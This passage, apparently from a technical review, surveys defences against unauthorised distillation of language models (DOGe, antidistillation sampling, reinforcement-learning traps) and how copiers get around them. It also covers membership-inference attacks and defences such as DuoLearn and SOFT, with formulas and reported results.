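Dummy classes have no obvious equivalent in language models, because almost any token is correct in some context. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (Tran, Liu and Xiong, 2025) rejects both SELENA, which trains 25 sub-models, and adversarial regularisation because they require too much computation for language models. DP-SGD carries over but reduces accuracy.

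### The dispute over Chinese models

Distillation of language models has become a subject of dispute between the United States and China. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek was accused in 2025 of training its R1 model on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the accusation, but it resurfaced in 2026. In a September advisory cited in the paper, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones.

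Distillation is an ordinary technique. OpenAI offers it to customers as a service, as Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The dispute is about companies using it to copy a competitor's model without permission.

The scale of an attack matters for any defence. *ADS-C* cites Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign that produced over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign.

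### Retraining the output layer

DOGe (Defensive Output Generation) is the nearest equivalent to MISLEADER and HoneypotNet, which train image classifiers against simulated thieves. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain only the output layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each token. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_t m_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t \,\|\, Q_t\big)$$

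$P_t$ holds the victim's probabilities for token $t$ and $Q_t$ those of a small proxy model. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer. The first term keeps the answers correct, while the second pushes the reasoning away from what the proxy would write. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but its text says that training maximises the divergence.)

DOGe's training takes only 100 steps, and the new layer adds no computation when the model answers. But the proxy is never trained on the victim's text, so the training includes no check of whether a copy would learn badly from it. DOGe relies on the assumption that text to which a small model assigns low probability is also hard to learn from.

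Li and colleagues trained the defence on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a victim with 7 billion weights and two copies with about 1 billion.

| Model | School maths | Harder maths | Science questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama copy | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
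| Gemma copy | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The defence made the copies perform worse even on subjects outside the defence's training data. The baseline for these drops is unclear, because Li and colleagues describe it in one place as a copy of the undefended victim and in another as the small model before any distillation. If the second is right, the results show that training on the protected text made the small model worse, but not how much a thief would have gained from unprotected text. A thief who saw a copy get worse could also discard the text and keep the original small model.

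The strength of the defence, $\lambda$, is hard to set. The victim stayed accurate at $\lambda = 0.00003$, the value used in the main tests. A third of that value gave only modest protection, and about three times that value reduced both models' accuracy to nearly zero. The reasoning can also look odd to honest users. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 19% to 31% of samples as unnatural, depending on the dataset, and one published example mixes languages. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) saw nonsensical tokens and translated words when they reproduced the method in *Antidistillation is Cheap*.

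DOGe also protects the reasoning text, which many users never see, and deliberately leaves the final answer alone. According to Javaheri and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text. A summary might remove many of DOGe's odd word choices, which are meant to mislead the copy.

### Reinforcement learning against copying

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, retrain the victim by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The objective is

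$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim V_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(V_\theta \,\|\, V_0) + \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(V_\theta \,\|\, P)$$

$R$ rewards good answers, the second term keeps the model close to the original victim $V_0$, and the third pushes the model away from a small proxy $P$. Reversing the sign of $\eta$ makes the victim easier to distil, so a developer can use the same method to train its own small models. The table gives accuracy on maths problems and common-sense questions.

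| Task and victim | Victim, before | Victim, protected | Small model, before distillation | Copy of original victim | Copy of protected victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 64.9% | 41.3% | 49.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths, Qwen 8B | 62.5% | 65.1% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 21.5% |
| Common sense, Gemma 12B | 78.6% | 79.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 27.6% |
| Common sense, Qwen 8B | 83.7% | 83.9% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 26.3% |

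The protected victim models lost no accuracy on these tasks, and the accuracy of their copies collapsed. But the two Qwen rows are weak evidence of protection, because copying the original victim did not improve the small model either.

A bigger problem is that the test thief is unlike a real one. In Zhan and colleagues' distillation method, the copy writes an answer and the victim's probabilities for each token guide its training. An interface that returns only text does not supply those probabilities, and the defence seems to work largely by corrupting them. Given right and wrong answers written by the small model, the original Gemma victim favoured the wrong one on 22.8% of the maths problems, and the protected victim on 38.5%. The main results do not include a thief who trains on the victim's own text, without using these probabilities. The method also needs more computation than DOGe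 because it retrains the victim by reinforcement learning, which Zhan and colleagues say usually takes more computation than distilling a copy.

### Choosing harmful tokens as the model writes

Antidistillation sampling leaves the victim's weights unchanged and alters its choice of tokens instead. Savani and colleagues use a proxy with weights $\theta_P$ to estimate how much training on each possible next token would harm a copy. They first compute $g$, the gradient of the proxy's loss on a set of test problems. Each token then gets a score

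$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p(y;\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(y;\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Moving the weights along $g$ makes the proxy worse at the problems. A token that becomes more likely after this move would push a copy in the same bad direction. The victim adds $\lambda\hat\Delta(y)$ to each token's log-probability before picking one, where $\hat\Delta(y)$ is the token's score. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of −1 and +1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the more harmful token is now more likely.

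The provider can adjust $\lambda$ at any time, whereas DOGe has to be retrained. But every token requires two extra passes through the proxy, which had 3 billion weights in tests with a 7-billion-weight victim. The victim also becomes less accurate. When its accuracy on GSM8K was 70%, a copy trained on its text did worse than a small model that had not been distilled. Making the victim's token choices more random had the same effect only when its accuracy fell to 20%.

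*ADS-C* adapts the method to image classifiers, where the direct version works badly. Classifiers are so confident that a small change to their probabilities has no effect, while a larger one lowers the victim's accuracy faster than the copy's. *ADS-C* therefore gives each image the largest change that keeps its top class the same, so the victim's accuracy cannot fall. Copies trained on the changed probabilities lost 17.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10.

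However, those copies were 17.1 and 29.7 points less accurate than copies trained on the top label alone. A thief who ignored the probabilities would therefore avoid almost all of the loss in accuracy. With text, a thief has no such untouched label to use, but the provider has to change the words themselves rather than only the probabilities, which can harm honest users.

### How thieves get around these defences

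In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) gave the thief in Savani and colleagues' experiment a few realistic advantages. Deleting repeated passages from the collected answers was alone enough for the copy to outperform the undistilled model at every setting where the victim kept at least 70% accuracy. Repeating a query when the answer was wrong helped further. With twice as many queries as problems, the copy recovered nearly all its accuracy at the three weakest settings. A provider cannot easily forbid repeated queries, because honest users of a less accurate model would also need them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) likewise found that defences leaked substantially more when the copy was trained with more weight on the most useful answers.

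A thief can also keep training the copy after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the victim's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The copies were worse at first, but after reinforcement learning those from the two weaker settings did almost as well as a copy of the undefended victim. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it left the victim nearly useless. In further tests, copies trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries did about as well after reinforcement learning as copies trained on the full reasoning. These copies had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only maths, so the results may differ for the much larger models that companies train.

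Providers can also defend a model by rewriting its text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite the victim's reasoning before the user sees it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay instead steer the victim into confusing styles, which typically lowered copies' accuracy on maths by 6% to 12%. Having a 14-billion-weight model tidy up the stolen text undid the protection.

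Li and colleagues did not test DOGe against any of these attackers. Rewriting the outputs seems especially likely to weaken the defence, since it would replace the unusual wording while keeping the correct answer.

### How reliable are membership tests on language models?

A membership attack on a language model usually starts from the average loss over a text's tokens. This works poorly because some texts are much easier to predict than others. Tran and colleagues ran four attacks on three models, each fine-tuned on 3,000 texts without protection. Three of the attacks had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a defence that brought those figures to 0.5 would have achieved very little.

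The fourth attack subtracts the loss of a reference model that did not train on the text, to correct for how hard the text is to predict. It reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on Wikipedia articles and 0.80 to 0.86 on news. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 57.4% of the Wikipedia members for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 17.0% for the larger Llama 2. On news, it identified at most 2.6% of members for any model, so even the best of these attacks is a weak test of whether a defence protects the most exposed news articles.

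*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging over the whole text hides evidence of membership, because a model memorises only a few short passages. Its attack examines short windows of tokens separately and reached an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.703 for an older attack.

All these results are for fine-tuning, where a model may be trained on the same small dataset many times (20 times for GPT-2). A text that appears once among billions in pretraining should affect the model much less, so a good result on fine-tuned models does not mean that anyone can reliably test which texts a model was pretrained on.

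### Learning some tokens and unlearning others

Tran and colleagues' defence, DuoLearn, treats each token separately. The developer first trains a reference model on similar texts that are not in the private dataset. During fine-tuning, each token gets a score

$$s(t_i) = \log P_{\text{ref}}(t_i) - \log P_\theta(t_i)$$

where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the model in training gives it 0.8, the score is −2.1, which suggests memorisation. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the score is +0.7, and the model still has something to learn. In each batch, the model learns the highest-scoring tokens $T_h$ and unlearns the lowest-scoring ones $T_m$:

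$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(T_h) - \alpha\, L_{\text{CE}}(T_m)$$

For GPT-2, $T_h$ held 60% of the tokens, $T_m$ held up to 20%, and $\alpha$ was 0.8. Like RelaxLoss, the method sometimes raises the training loss on purpose, but only for tokens that the model seems to have memorised.

The table gives the Wikipedia results, with DP-SGD at ε = 8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

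| Model | Perplexity: no defence | DP-SGD | DuoLearn | Reference attack's AUC: no defence | DP-SGD | DuoLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 12.7 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 0.967 | 0.536 | 0.463 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 6.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 0.985 | 0.524 | 0.485 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.936 | 0.516 | 0.440 |

DuoLearn stopped the reference attack with much less damage to the model than DP-SGD did. For Pythia, each pass through the data took 2.85 minutes, compared with 2.10 without a defence and 3.19 with DP-SGD, not counting the time to train the reference model. DuoLearn needs the reference model, because when Tran and colleagues chose tokens by their loss alone, the model's predictions on new text got worse as training went on.

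On Llama 2, DuoLearn lowers the attack's AUC to 0.440, but an attacker can reverse the test and reach 0.560, because an AUC below 0.5 means that the model now fits members less well than non-members. That is higher than the 0.516 against DP-SGD, although Tran and colleagues describe DuoLearn's protection as slightly better. An attacker who knows about the defence might do better still by looking for texts in which some tokens are unexpectedly unlikely because the model has unlearned them. Tran and colleagues did test a stronger attack, in which the attacker supplies the model that the developer fine-tunes, and DuoLearn reduced its AUC from 0.911 to 0.499. But that attack was not designed around DuoLearn, and they did not use canaries to measure the risk to the most exposed texts.

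### Rewriting the texts before fine-tuning

*SOFT* (2025) changes the data instead of the loss. It uses the model's loss to find the training texts that influence the model most and replaces them with paraphrases, so the model learns much of the content without seeing the original wording. In the paper's own tests on Wikipedia text, fine-tuning without SOFT raised the simple loss attack's success score from 0.017 to 0.621. With SOFT, the score after fine-tuning was 0.016. The window-based attack is a more independent test because it came later and was stronger than the attack it was compared with. SOFT reduced its AUC from 0.837 to about 0.494, and the attack found only 1.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

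Paraphrasing hides a text's wording better than its content. If a medical note records that a named patient has a rare disease, a faithful paraphrase will too, and the model may still learn it. An attacker could also paraphrase the note in several ways and test each version, much as altered records got around Split-AI. The window-based attack tests for memorised wording, so its failure against SOFT does not rule out either risk.
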